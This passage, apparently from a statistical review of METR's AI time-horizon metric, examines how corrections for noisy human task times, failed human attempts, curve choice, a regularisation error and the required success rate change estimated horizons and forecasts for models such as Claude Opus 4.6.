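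Barry tried two corrections. The simpler one was to cap every task length at eight hours, because several tasks probably do take at least that long. The cap cut the 50% horizons of recent models by 10–15% and affected older models less. Some horizons still exceeded eight hours, which Barry took as a sign that wildly overestimated task lengths were not causing the long horizons.

The other correction was SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". Nobody can remove the noise from the lengths, but an analyst can add more and see what happens:

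1. Multiply the task lengths by random errors whose variance is λ times that of the existing noise. Barry made 200 noisy datasets for each value of λ.
2. Compute the time horizon for each dataset, and fit the formula (noisy horizon)/(observed horizon) = exp(βλ).
3. Set λ to −1, which stands for removing the existing noise. The corrected horizon is the observed one times exp(−β).

The correction lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes, and raised its 80% horizon by 9%. Other success curves gave corrected 50% horizons between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes, closer together than before the correction. This agreement offers limited reassurance, because every version assumes the same amount of noise and extrapolates in the same way. When Barry added about as much noise as the data already contain, the 95% range across simulations ran from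 no change to a 150% increase. He concluded that the true correction for frontier models could be anything from zero to a 60% reduction.

The correction made little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5, so it also lowers the estimate of recent growth. For the two systems that were six doublings and 24 months apart, shrinking only the later horizon by 36% leaves 5.35 doublings and raises the doubling time from 4 months to 4.5. The wait for a work-month would then be 20 months instead of 15. A trend line through many older systems would change less.

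### People who fail or give up

Humans succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks in the first suite. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times and leaves out the failures. Suppose two contractors finish a task in 1 and 2 hours, and a third gives up after 8. METR would put the task's length at 1.4 hours. If the third contractor would have needed at least 8 hours to finish, the geometric mean of all three times would be at least 2.5 hours.

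Survival analysis can include failed attempts, just as it includes patients who are still alive at the end of a medical study. Each success after t hours contributes the probability density of finishing at t, and each failure after c hours contributes the probability of needing longer than c. The analyst then picks the distribution of completion times that makes the observed results most likely.

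Kwa and colleagues had reasons for leaving out failed attempts. Many contractors seemed to fail because they lacked the expertise, got bored or were interrupted, which has little to do with how hard the task is for an AI system. The pay scheme also encouraged them to guess quickly or give up early and move on to a task where they expected to earn more. Even so, Kwa and colleagues accept that leaving out failures biases their estimates of task length downward, especially for long tasks, where often fewer than half the attempts succeed. If those tasks are longer than METR estimates, AI systems have been improving faster than its trend shows.

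In ErnestScribbler's robustness check of November 2026, counting the failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47% but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The unevenness that worried Kwa and colleagues therefore seems to have a limited effect on the trend.

The table applies these changes to the running example, holding the doubling time fixed. The last row gives ErnestScribbler's systematic error for comparison.

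| Change to the human times | Effect on the 50% horizon | Work-month date, doubling every 4 months | Work-month date, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic instead of geometric mean | about +25% | 1 month earlier | 2 months earlier |
| Cap at 8 hours | −10% to −15% | up to 1 month later | 1–2 months later |
| SIMEX noise correction | −36% | 3 months later | 5 months later |
| Counting failed attempts | +28% to +47% | 1–2 months earlier | 2–4 months earlier |
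| Systematic error in either direction | × 2.3 or ÷ 2.3 | 5 months either way | 8 months either way |

The corrections for noise and for failed attempts move the horizon in opposite directions. Applying both to Opus 4.6 would give a horizon of roughly 10 to 11 hours, not far below the published 12, which is a reason not to adopt one correction without the other. This estimate is crude because the two figures come from separate analyses and the second isn't specific to this model.

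ErnestScribbler could not test whether more skilled people worked on the harder tasks, a bias that might change the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues tried to match contractors to suitable tasks, and the contractors' skills varied a lot. If the people who did the long tasks were twice as fast as those who did the short ones, the long tasks would take a typical contractor twice as long as METR's figures suggest. The two systems in the earlier example would then be seven doublings apart, and the doubling time would be 3.4 months instead of 4. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

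## Fitting success against task length

Once every run is scored as a pass or a fail and every task has a human time, the analyst can fit the success curve. The choice of curve matters because the raw results are uneven. The blogger shash42 pointed out in *How to game the METR plot* (2025) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of runs on tasks that take people one to two hours but none on tasks of two to four hours. METR's curve gave a 50% time horizon of 59 minutes, rather than the around two hours those figures suggest, because the failures on longer tasks pulled the whole curve down.

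### METR's formula

METR describes each AI system with two numbers, a horizon and a slope. As Barry writes it in his March note, the probability that the system completes a task is

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

where t is the task's human time, h is the system's 50% time horizon, β is the slope and log is the natural logarithm. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the bracket is zero and p is 50%. The formula is simpler when written as odds:

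p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β

With β = 1, doubling a task's length halves the odds of success. With β = 0.5, the task has to be four times as long to halve them. Solving for t gives the time horizon at any required success rate p:

h · ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is h · (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the fitted curve. Opus 4.6 has an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon, so its β is about 0.6.

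To fit the curve, a program searches for the h and β that maximise

Σ w · [S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)]

The sum runs over the tasks. S is the system's success rate on the task, p is the probability the curve gives for it, and w is a weight that stops large groups of similar tasks from dominating. The program fits each system separately, so one system's results don't affect another's slope.

A curve with only two parameters can't fit its top and bottom independently. Kwa mentions in a January note for METR that a system's 80% horizon can get shorter as a result of improvement on tasks it passes about 20% of the time, because the curve flattens to fit the new successes.

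### How failures on easy tasks lengthen the horizon

Each failed run adds a penalty of −log(1 − p) to the sum above. The penalty is 0.7 if the curve predicted a 50% chance of success and 6.9 if it predicted 99.9%. AI systems occasionally fail trivial tasks, on which a steep curve predicts near-certain success. A few such failures add a large penalty to a steep curve, so the program fits a flatter one.

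The table compares two curves for an invented system that passes two-thirds of its runs on three-hour tasks.

| | Steep curve (β = 1) | Flat curve (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 1-minute tasks | 99.7% | 96.4% |
| Success on 3-hour tasks | 67% | 67% |
| 50% time horizon | 6 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% time horizon | 90 minutes | 45 minutes |

If the system fails one in thirty of the one-minute tasks, the flat curve fits them far better. Choosing it doubles the 50% horizon and halves the 80% horizon, even though the system's results on long tasks are the same.

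Flattening the curve raises this system's 50% horizon because its results come mostly from tasks that it usually passes. The curve therefore tilts around a point above 50%, and a flatter curve falls from that point to 50% at a longer task length. The same is true of all the strongest systems, because METR's suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours. A weak system fails most of the suite, so its curve tilts around a point below 50%, and flattening it shortens the 50% horizon.

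Barry tested the effect on Opus 4.6 by changing its results so that it passed every run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Although the changed results were strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. In the running example, starting from 9 hours instead of 12 would delay the forecast date for a work-month horizon by two or three months. No other system's 50% horizon fell much in this test, probably because the others' horizons were further from the suite's longest tasks.

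### The regularisation error

Until March 2026, METR's program was flattening the curves for another reason as well. Instead of the sum above, it maximised

C · (the sum) − β²

with C set to 10. Statisticians call such a penalty regularisation. It discourages extreme parameter values that merely reflect noise, and common software for logistic regression applies it by default. Here it pulled every slope towards zero, which would mean that task length makes no difference to success. Barry saw no good reason for a pull in that direction.

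The penalty lowered the 50% horizons of weak systems, raised those of strong ones and lowered all 80% horizons. It therefore exaggerated growth in the 50% horizon. METR corrected this on 3 March, eleven days after adding Opus 4.6, according to the update log on its time-horizon page. The correction cut recent systems' 50% horizons by up to 20%, which is a third of a doubling, or one to two months of growth in the running example. If the cut affected only the later of the two systems in the earlier example, the doubling time would rise from 4 months to 4.2.

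METR's confidence intervals did not reveal the error because every refit contained it. The code still includes the penalty, but C is now 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

### Barry's comparison of curves

The discovery of one mistake made Barry wonder how much the results depended on other modelling choices. He refitted METR's data with about ten alternatives, most of them meant to make the curve less sensitive to failures on easy tasks:

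- **A shared slope.** All AI systems have the same β, and only h differs between them.
- **A reliability ceiling.** Multiplying p by 0.995 leaves at least a 1 in 200 chance of failure on any task, roughly the rate at which people fail trivial tasks. One version also allowed for repeated runs of a task tending to have the same result.
- **Curves of another shape.** The Cauchy curve, ½ + arctan(x)/π, approaches 100% much more slowly than the logistic. The Weibull curve comes from survival analysis and treats a failure as a death.
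- **Least squares.** The program minimises the squared gap between predicted and actual success rates. A failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% then costs four times as much as one on an even-odds task, instead of ten.
- **No formula.** Isotonic regression assumes only that success never rises with task length. Barry also tried a flexible spline (a smooth curve made of joined pieces) for each system, a local regression and a rolling average over tasks within a factor of two in length.

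The reasonable alternatives shortened the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by up to 35%, a factor of about 1.5, and lengthened its 80% horizon by up to 100%, a factor of 2. The horizons of other systems generally changed less.

Barry lists some of these horizons after his correction for noise in the human times, together with the percentage change that the correction made. Undoing the correction gives approximate horizons for each curve:

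| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Wait for a work-month, doubling every 4 months | Wait for a work-month, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic | 12.0 hours | 1.2 hours | 15 months | 27 months |
| Reliability ceiling | 11.2 hours | 1.3 hours | 16 months | 27 months |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 1.1 hours | 16 months | 27 months |
| Shared slope | 8.4 hours | 1.6 hours | 17 months | 30 months |

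The ceiling and the Weibull curve hardly change the forecast. The shared slope matters more because it is closer to the slopes of weaker systems, whose curves are steeper than Opus 4.6's. If the older system in the earlier example kept its horizon, the doubling time would also rise from 4 months to 4.4, and the wait from 15 months to 19.

Barry used held-out data to test which curve predicts best. For each system and each family of similar tasks, he removed the system's results on that family, refitted the curve to the remaining results, and predicted the missing ones. This is stricter than leaving out single tasks, because near-copies of a missing task would remain in the data and reveal its likely result.

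The shared slope had the lowest error on both of Barry's measures. He had first tried a penalty that pulls each system's slope towards the average slope instead of towards zero. Predictions kept improving as he strengthened the pull, which in the limit gives every system the same slope. With this few tasks, estimating a separate slope for each system apparently adds more noise than information. The local regression, the Weibull curve and most of the other logistic versions had similar errors.

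Gulyas (2026), in *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, ranked the curves differently. On 18 systems released between March 2023 and December 2025, isotonic regression beat METR's logistic curve, with a mean squared error of 0.1115 against 0.1212 in five-fold cross-validation (fitting on four-fifths of the data and predicting the rest, five times over). If families of similar tasks were split across the five parts, that would favour the more flexible isotonic curve, which may explain the disagreement with Barry. The choice matters little for forecasting, since switching curves changed the doubling time of the 50% horizon from 121 days to 130, or about 7%.

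### One conversion from human time to difficulty

METR's formula also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Kwa had suggested replacing this straight line with a spline. He had not done so partly because there were few tasks and because METR runs roughly 300,000 fits to reproduce its results, mostly for the confidence intervals. If each system gets its own spline, as in Barry's comparison, the curve's shape has to be estimated from that system's results alone.

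Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, instead fitted one spline to all the systems together. They used METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. In their Model 1, the log-odds of success are

α − β · f(log₂ t)

Each system has its own ability, α, but all systems share the slope β and the function f, which converts a task's human time into its difficulty for AI. The function can curve but never decreases. If f is a straight line, the formula reduces to the logistic curve with a shared slope.

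Model 2 is an item response model, which estimates the AI systems' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together. Task difficulties vary around the value that f gives for each task's length, and tasks in the same family tend to deviate in the same direction. The model also accounts for the strong agreement between repeated runs, so eight identical results count for less than eight independent ones. To get a success curve, Nguyen and Fithian average the success probability over the spread of difficulties at each length.

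They compared both models with the shared-slope logistic curve, which had beaten METR's original method on 11 of 12 measures. They divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each model to four of them, and used it to predict the results in the fifth. The 12 measures come from four scores, each calculated with three ways of weighting tasks. Two of the scores grade the predicted probabilities, one by their logarithm and the other by their squared error.

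The other two scores evaluate the horizons themselves, at required success rates of about 50% and 80%. The 50% score penalizes a failure on a task shorter than the horizon as much as a success on a longer one. The 80% score penalizes the failure four times as much as the success, because a system should rarely fail on tasks shorter than its 80% horizon.

Both models had a lower average error than the baseline on all 12 measures. Much of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. For most individual systems, there is too little data to show an improvement, and for the strongest ones the three success curves are nearly identical. A better conversion of human time therefore does little to help estimate the horizon of a system like Opus 4.6.

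### The flat region from 2 to 30 minutes

The fitted f is close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that interval, longer tasks are hardly any more difficult for AI, so a small gain in ability can greatly increase a system's horizon.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks lowers the log-odds of success by 0.4, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours lowers them by 1.6. If ability rises by 1.6 a year, the horizon takes three months to go from 3 minutes to 30 minutes, and another year to reach 5 hours. Both jumps are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart, but the doubling time goes from under a month to 3.6 months even though ability rises at a constant rate.

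The new estimates of the 50% horizon for some GPT-4-era systems are outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that a system with a 4-minute horizon may differ little from one with a 15-minute horizon, because the two have similar chances of success on tasks of every length.

The flat region does not necessarily undermine METR's trend, which runs straight through it. When Nguyen and Fithian put the abilities from Model 2 on the same scale as METR's published horizons, the two series were almost identical (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). METR's figures matched these abilities more closely than they matched Model 2's own time horizons.

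This is probably because a system's estimated ability depends on its results on every task, while the flat region covers only part of the suite. A straight line is close enough to f overall to give nearly the right abilities, even where it gives the wrong times. Nguyen and Fithian stress that the match would have failed if f had been less straight.

METR's chart is a good record of general ability on these tasks, but its time axis should not be taken literally between 2 and 30 minutes. Its straight trend means that ability has risen by about the same amount each year. This is better evidence for the growth rate than for any single horizon. Forecasting also requires converting ability to hours, because the target is a length of work.

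### Choosing a curve at the edge of the data

Testing predictions on held-out data is a sound way to choose between curves where tasks are plentiful. A shared slope predicts better than separate slopes, and the test reveals a bend in f that a straight line misses. But for the strongest systems, the 50% horizon lies where tasks are scarce. A score averaged over the whole suite depends mostly on shorter tasks, so it is a weaker test of the curve near that horizon.

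The two curves for the invented system are hard to tell apart without many long tasks. On eight-hour tasks, the steep curve predicts 43% success and the flat one 55%. If the system either always passes or always fails each task, separating these predictions by two standard errors would take about 70 tasks of that length. On 24-hour tasks, the predictions are 20% and 41%, so about 20 tasks would be enough. But only five of METR's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

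One-minute tasks would easily separate the same two curves, but that helps only if one formula fits both short and long tasks, and the failures on trivial tasks are a reason to doubt that. Using a shared slope avoids some of this trouble because the slope is estimated partly from weaker systems, whose 50% horizons fall in the middle of the suite. That makes it the better default, but it assumes that success declines with task length as steeply for strong systems as for weak ones.

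*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) tested OpenAI's model when it had to answer without first writing out its reasoning. Across 31 short-answer benchmarks, the logistic fit gave a 50% horizon of 2.5 hours. But the results did little to determine where the curve should fall, because Astra had almost perfect scores on many of the benchmarks and few of the tasks were long.

The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed Astra would score zero on all of them. The slope doubled, the 50% horizon dropped to 19 minutes, and the 80% horizon rose from 60 to 90 seconds. With other guesses about how many benchmarks were missing and how long their tasks were, the median estimate ranged from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours.

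A reader objected that the original curve did not predict zero scores on those tasks, so the assumption needed another justification. The researchers answered that Astra did badly on some much shorter puzzles, such as sudoku, and that success on day-long tasks without written reasoning would be surprising. Their estimate is more believable than 2.5 hours, but it depends heavily on that judgement.

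Predictive scores have similar limits elsewhere in a forecast. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, found that four shapes of trend line scored nearly equally on METR's data but led to very different forecasts. Zhao proved that different failure processes can produce the same success curve, so even a perfectly measured curve isn't enough to determine how failures arise during a task.

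METR's November 2026 update adds tasks estimated to take humans far longer than those in the earlier suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These tasks extend the range in which an analyst can check a curve, but the analyst also has to recheck f, the conversion from human time to difficulty, in that range. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that f stays straight beyond 30 hours. If it flattens, horizons could jump from days to months with little gain in ability, and if it steepens, the trend could slow even though AI systems improve as fast as before.

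## Choosing the required success rate

A success curve gives a different time horizon for each required success rate. At its 50% horizon, a system fails half the time, which is too often for much of the work people would like to hand over. Requiring 80% or 99% success shortens the horizon by an amount that depends on the shape of the curve.

### From 50% to 80% and 99%

On METR's logistic curve, with a 50% horizon of h and a slope of β, success falls to a required rate p at a task length of

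t = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The bracket equals 1 at 50%, 1/4 at 80% and 1/99 at 99%. A smaller β flattens the curve and increases the exponent, so the horizon shrinks more as p rises.

Two other curves come from survival analysis. If the risk of failure is the same in every minute of human time, success halves with every further h of task length, so p = 2^(−t/h) and

t = h · ln(p)/ln(0.5)

The Weibull curve adds a shape parameter κ and raises this ratio of logarithms to the power 1/κ. Taken at face value, κ below 1 means the risk of failure falls as the task goes on, and κ above 1 means it rises.

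The table applies these formulas to a system with a 50% horizon of 12 hours. It uses a doubling time of 4 months to calculate the wait for a horizon of one work-month (167 hours). At a required success rate of 50%, the wait is 15 months.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Wait for a work-month at 80% | Wait for a work-month at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 3.9 hours (0.32 h) | 10 minutes (0.0145 h) | 22 months | 40 months |
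| Logistic, β = 1 | 3 hours (0.25 h) | 7 minutes (0.0101 h) | 23 months | 42 months |
| Logistic, β = 0.7 | 1.7 hours (0.14 h) | 1 minute (0.0014 h) | 27 months | 53 months |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 1.8 hours (0.15 h) | 37 seconds (0.0009 h) | 26 months | 56 months |

All four curves give the same horizon at a 50% success rate. The longest horizon is a little over twice the shortest at 80%, and 17 times at 99%. The logistic curve for Opus 4.6, with a slope of about 0.6, would give a 99% horizon of 20 seconds.

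The required success rate changes the growth rate only if the slope changes over time. If the slope is constant, raising the required rate shrinks every system's horizon by the same factor, so the doubling time stays the same. Kwa and colleagues found doubling times of 212 days at 50% and 213 days at 80%. A reader of the blog post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* listed the ratio of the 50% to the 80% horizon for twelve OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The ratio ranged from 3.5 to 6.8 with no obvious trend. The more recent Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 fit this pattern less well, with ratios above 10.

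Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon rose from 59 minutes to 12 hours (3.6 doublings), while the 80% horizon rose from 15 to 70 minutes (2.2 doublings). The comparison is rough because the two models' figures come from different versions of METR's suite, and the older figures predate the correction of the regularisation error. Even so, an analyst should check the assumption that both horizons are still doubling at the same rate.

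### Why METR doesn't report 99% horizons

Kwa estimates in METR's January note that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, but the whole suite has only 228. So many are needed because a system that fails 1% of the time still has a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tasks in a row (0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.05). A perfect record on fewer tasks would therefore be weak evidence of 99% reliability.

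The tasks would also have to be nearly free of errors. If 2% of them were broken, even a perfect system would score 98%, and every system's estimated 99% horizon would be zero. METR adds that the tasks would need to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time. It expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% trends are similar.

The 80% horizon is easier to measure because it is about an hour for Opus 4.6, and METR has many more tasks of that length than of 12 hours. It still depends on the choice of curve, but less so after correcting for noise in the human times. With that correction, five curves in Barry's March 2026 note, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, gave 80% horizons between 1 hour 14 minutes and 1 hour 30 minutes.

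### Ord's half-life and Hamilton's Weibull fits

When there isn't enough data at 99%, a theory of why systems fail might show which curve to extend. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed that long tasks consist of many steps and that failing any step fails the task. Under this theory, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so a system with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. The 50% horizon is then the system's half-life, measured in the time the work takes a human.

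This curve has one parameter where METR's has two, and Ord judged that it fitted the data about as well. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, while METR estimated 15. It would also explain why the 50% and 80% horizons doubled at the same rate, since halving the risk per minute doubles both.

People did better on long tasks than a constant half-life would predict. METR's contractors succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies a success rate of 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at recovering from mistakes, and pointed out that pooling people of different ability could produce the same pattern.

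Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found κ below 1 for every AI system and for people. It was about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. Hamilton took this to mean that the risk of failure falls during a task, and that it falls faster for people. More capable models had a lower risk throughout the task, but their κ was no closer to that of people.

These fits led Ord to give up the assumption of constant risk in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), mainly because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. But they did not settle which curve to use at 99%. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve was better for seven models and METR's logistic for another seven. The two curves are nearly the same at success rates between 20% and 80%, but according to Ord the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic's. He slightly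 prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible a priori, and he considers 99% horizons deeply uncertain.

### Why the curve can't show how risk changes within a task

A curve that shows success falling with task length combines results from many different tasks, each of one length. The curve alone is not enough to show that the risk of failure declines during a task, because differences in difficulty between tasks could produce the same shape.

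Suppose the risk of failure is constant within every task, but half of the tasks are easy for a system (a half-life of 10 hours) and half are hard (a half-life of 1 hour). On one-hour tasks, the system passes 93% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones, or 72% overall. If all tasks carried the same constant risk, the success rate would then be 51% at two hours and 4% at ten, but the averages in this example are 56% and 25%. Success on hard tasks falls faster as tasks get longer, so more of the system's successes come from easy ones, and the average risk seems to fall although it never changes within any task.

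Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. In Zhao's model, a task of length t has a success probability of exp(−Z(t/s)^k), where s sets the time scale and Z is the task's difficulty, which varies between tasks. Risk falls during a task if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Zhao proved that any k at least as large as β can produce a logistic curve with slope β. For Opus 4.6, whose β is about 0.6, the same curve is therefore compatible with falling, constant and rising risk. In a simulation with constant risk within every task, Zhao's Weibull fit gave a κ of 0.53, lower than Hamilton's values for leading models.

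Repeated runs of the same task supply some of the missing information. Two independent runs both succeed with probability exp(−2Z(t/s)^k), and

2(t/s)^k = (2^(1/k) · t/s)^k

So passing a task twice is as hard as passing a task 2^(1/k) times as long once. If risk is constant (k = 1), passing a one-hour task twice is as likely as passing a two-hour task once. If k = 2, the equivalent single task is about 1.4 hours long. For four passes, the factor is 4^(1/k). Merlet Echavarría's factor of 2.33 to 2.39 for four passes therefore implies a k of about 1.6, which means that risk rises during a task.

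Zhao's own estimates from METR's runs showed no sign of falling risk. On the later suite, the 95% interval for k was entirely above 1, indicating rising risk, for nine of the ten systems with horizons of at least 100 minutes. When Zhao used only tasks with measured human times, none of the ten intervals was entirely above 1, so the evidence that risk rises is fragile.

Even with repeated runs, reading k as a change in risk within a task requires assuming that the runs are independent and that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks. It also requires assuming that the opening steps of a long task are as hard as they would be if the task ended there. Zhao calls this last assumption the prefix assumption and tested it on chains of simple arithmetic in which each step uses the previous result. The open model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the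 task had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 when it had 48. For gpt-oss-20b, lengthening the task from 48 steps to 96 lowered success on the first 48 by about 32 percentage points. Much of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

If METR's longer tasks are also harder from the start, k will make the risk appear to rise even if it is constant. Evaluators usually can't detect this from final scores. They would have to record whether each run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint, on tasks that begin the same way but differ in length. The experiments used artificial tasks and two fairly small models, so it is unclear how badly the assumption fails for software work.

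This doesn't change the 80% horizon, which comes from the success curve regardless of why agents fail. But it weakens the case for using an assumed explanation of how agents fail to choose a curve at 99%.

### A typical task or a random task

"80% success on one-hour tasks" can mean either that the system has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task of typical difficulty or that it has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task drawn at random.

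Suppose a system has an 80% chance of success on a typical one-hour task (a logit of 1.39). An easier task of the same length has a logit 3 points higher and a harder one has a logit 3 points lower, which gives success rates of 99% and 17%. The easy task's rate can be at most 20 percentage points above the typical task's, while the hard task's is 63 points below it, so the average of the three is only 65%. If the typical task had a success rate of 50%, the other two would be at 95% and 5%, and the average would still be 50%. This is why the two definitions agree at 50% and differ at 80%.

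Moss used an item response model to estimate the spread of difficulty and found that the 80% horizon was roughly ten times longer for a typical task than for a random one. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon was 21 minutes on a typical task and 0.8 minutes on a random one, while METR's estimate was 15 minutes. Moss argued that the random-task horizon is the right one for practical purposes, and that METR's method, which doesn't model differences between tasks of the same length, overstated 80% horizons by about a factor of ten.

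The effect on forecasts was smaller. With a steady exponential trend, the average arrival date for one-month tasks at an 80% success rate moved from February 2029 for a typical task to October 2030 for a random one. With two accelerating trends, the date moved by 11 and 14 months.

Kwa and Barry agreed that the random task is the right target but replied that METR's estimate is already close to it. METR fits its curve to every run on every task of a given length, including hard ones, so the spread in difficulty flattens the curve and lowers the 80% horizon without any explicit averaging. For a recent model, probably Opus 4.5, Kwa compared METR's horizon of 42 minutes with Moss's horizons of around 110 minutes for the typical task and about 5 minutes for the random task. Moss conceded that METR's method does not measure the typical-task horizon, but doubted that it measures the random-task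 horizon either.

Barry's own Bayesian model also averaged over difficulty, and its 80% horizons for recent models were about twice METR's. He suspected that Moss's horizons were so low because the human times for some tasks are only estimates. If an estimate is badly wrong, the task looks unusually easy or hard for its length, and Moss's model treats the error as real variation in difficulty. Barry calculated horizons using only tasks with measured times.

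Barry's and Moss's models give estimates that differ by more than a factor of ten at an 80% success rate, although both are meant to describe a randomly chosen task. Much of the disagreement seems to be about how to treat unreliable human task times.

### Horizons relative to people

A fixed success rate doesn't show whether a system is better than a person, because people also fail more often on longer tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore compares each system's success curve with the one METR fitted to its contractors, and finds the task length at which the two cross. The system is more reliable than the contractors on tasks shorter than this and less reliable on longer ones. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 137 minutes and the contractors' was 98 minutes, and their curves crossed at about four and a half hours.

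This human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. If both exponential trends continue, the human-relative horizon would reach one month of work in December 2026 and the 50% horizon would reach it in November 2030.

Most of the difference in speed follows from the definition. Let b be the log-odds of success that the AI system loses with each doubling of task length, and B the same quantity for people. If h and H are their 50% horizons, the curves cross where b · log₂(h/t) = B · log₂(H/t), which gives

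t = h · (h/H)^(B/(b − B))

The system's horizon h appears twice in the formula, so each doubling of h multiplies the crossing point by 2^(b/(b − B)). The post gives slopes of B = 0.38 for people and b = 0.58 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so b/(b − B) is 2.9. If these slopes had stayed fixed while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months, the crossing point would have doubled every 2.3 months with no additional progress.

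The rest probably comes from AI systems' curves getting flatter and so closer to people's. A flatter curve isn't always an improvement, though, because failures on easy tasks also flatten it. Claude Opus 4.5 had a slope of 0.40, almost the same as people's, and a somewhat worse record on short tasks than the GPT-5 models. Its human-relative horizon was 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years, compared with 440 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Raising the slope from 0.40 to 0.41 makes the formula's result almost a thousand times smaller. The post warns against taking the 444 billion figure literally.

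A model's human-relative horizon depends just as much on the human curve. METR's curve puts its contractors' success rate on 16-hour tasks at 22%, but the contractors had reasons to give up early, so motivated professionals might do much better. If these professionals succeeded half the time, Opus 4.5's human-relative horizon would be 36 minutes, slightly shorter than the 39 minutes of the older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

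The projected date when AI systems overtake people at every task length varies less. It was September 2026 with METR's human curve, December 2026 if people pass half of 16-hour tasks, and April 2027 if they pass 80% of them. But all three dates assume a hyperbolic trend, which reaches infinity on a finite date, and the evidence for that shape depended on which models the analysis included.

The post is right that a fixed success rate can be the wrong standard for "human level". METR's human curve, extended to month-long tasks, gives a success rate of about 3%, so requiring an AI system to succeed 50% of the time would be far stricter than requiring it to match the contractors. Using this comparison in a forecast would require much better data on what people can do when they have good reason to finish.

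### Which rate for which question

A 50% success rate is the best choice for tracking progress because it is the easiest to estimate and the least sensitive to the type of curve used. The right rate for decisions about automation depends on how serious the consequences of a failure would be.

If a person can check the AI system's work in a fifth of the time the task would take, and does the task themselves when the work is wrong, delegating saves time on average whenever the success rate is above 20%. If nobody checks, and each unnoticed failure loses L times as much as a success gains, the success rate has to exceed L/(1 + L). For L = 49 that is 98%, which Kwa says some critical and hard-to-verify tasks require. With a logistic slope of 0.7 and a 4-month doubling time, requiring 98% instead of 50% delays the forecast date by 32 months. Kwa also cautions that failures on longer tasks may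 take more work to repair, so the loss from a failure may not stay constant as horizons grow.

For a rare but serious misuse, such as an attack on critical infrastructure, the relevant success rate may be well below 50%. Even a 10% chance of success could be unacceptable, and an attacker may be able to try again. Ten independent attempts with a 10% chance each have a 65% chance of at least one success. Repeated runs of the same task tend to end the same way, however, so the actual chance is lower.

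A 10% horizon is longer than a 50% horizon, and it depends on the choice of curve as much as a 99% horizon does. If a system has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, its 10% horizon is 40 hours if the risk of failure is constant throughout a task, and 277 hours on a logistic curve with a slope of 0.7. A safety assessment that reports only the 50% horizon could therefore miss longer tasks that the system would sometimes complete. Both 10% estimates exceed the longest task in the suite that METR used for Opus 4.6, so testing the system directly on a few long and dangerous tasks, with many runs of each, would be more informative than extending either curve.

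## Combining tasks and benchmarks into one number

A time horizon always depends on the collection of tasks used to measure it. Nguyen and Fithian define the success curve as the average success rate at each task length, over tasks drawn from some distribution. METR's suite represents a wider population of software work. An analyst who reweights or replaces tasks is describing a different population, so the horizon can change even though no system has become better or worse.

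### Weights within a suite

METR's 228 tasks belong to about 80 families of 1 to 20 similar tasks. Suppose a system passes all 16 tasks in one family, but only three of nine tasks that are unrelated to each other.

| Weighting | Weight of each task in the family of 16 | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Equal tasks | 1 | 76% |
| One over the square root of family size | 1/4 | 54% |
| Equal families | 1/16 | 40% |

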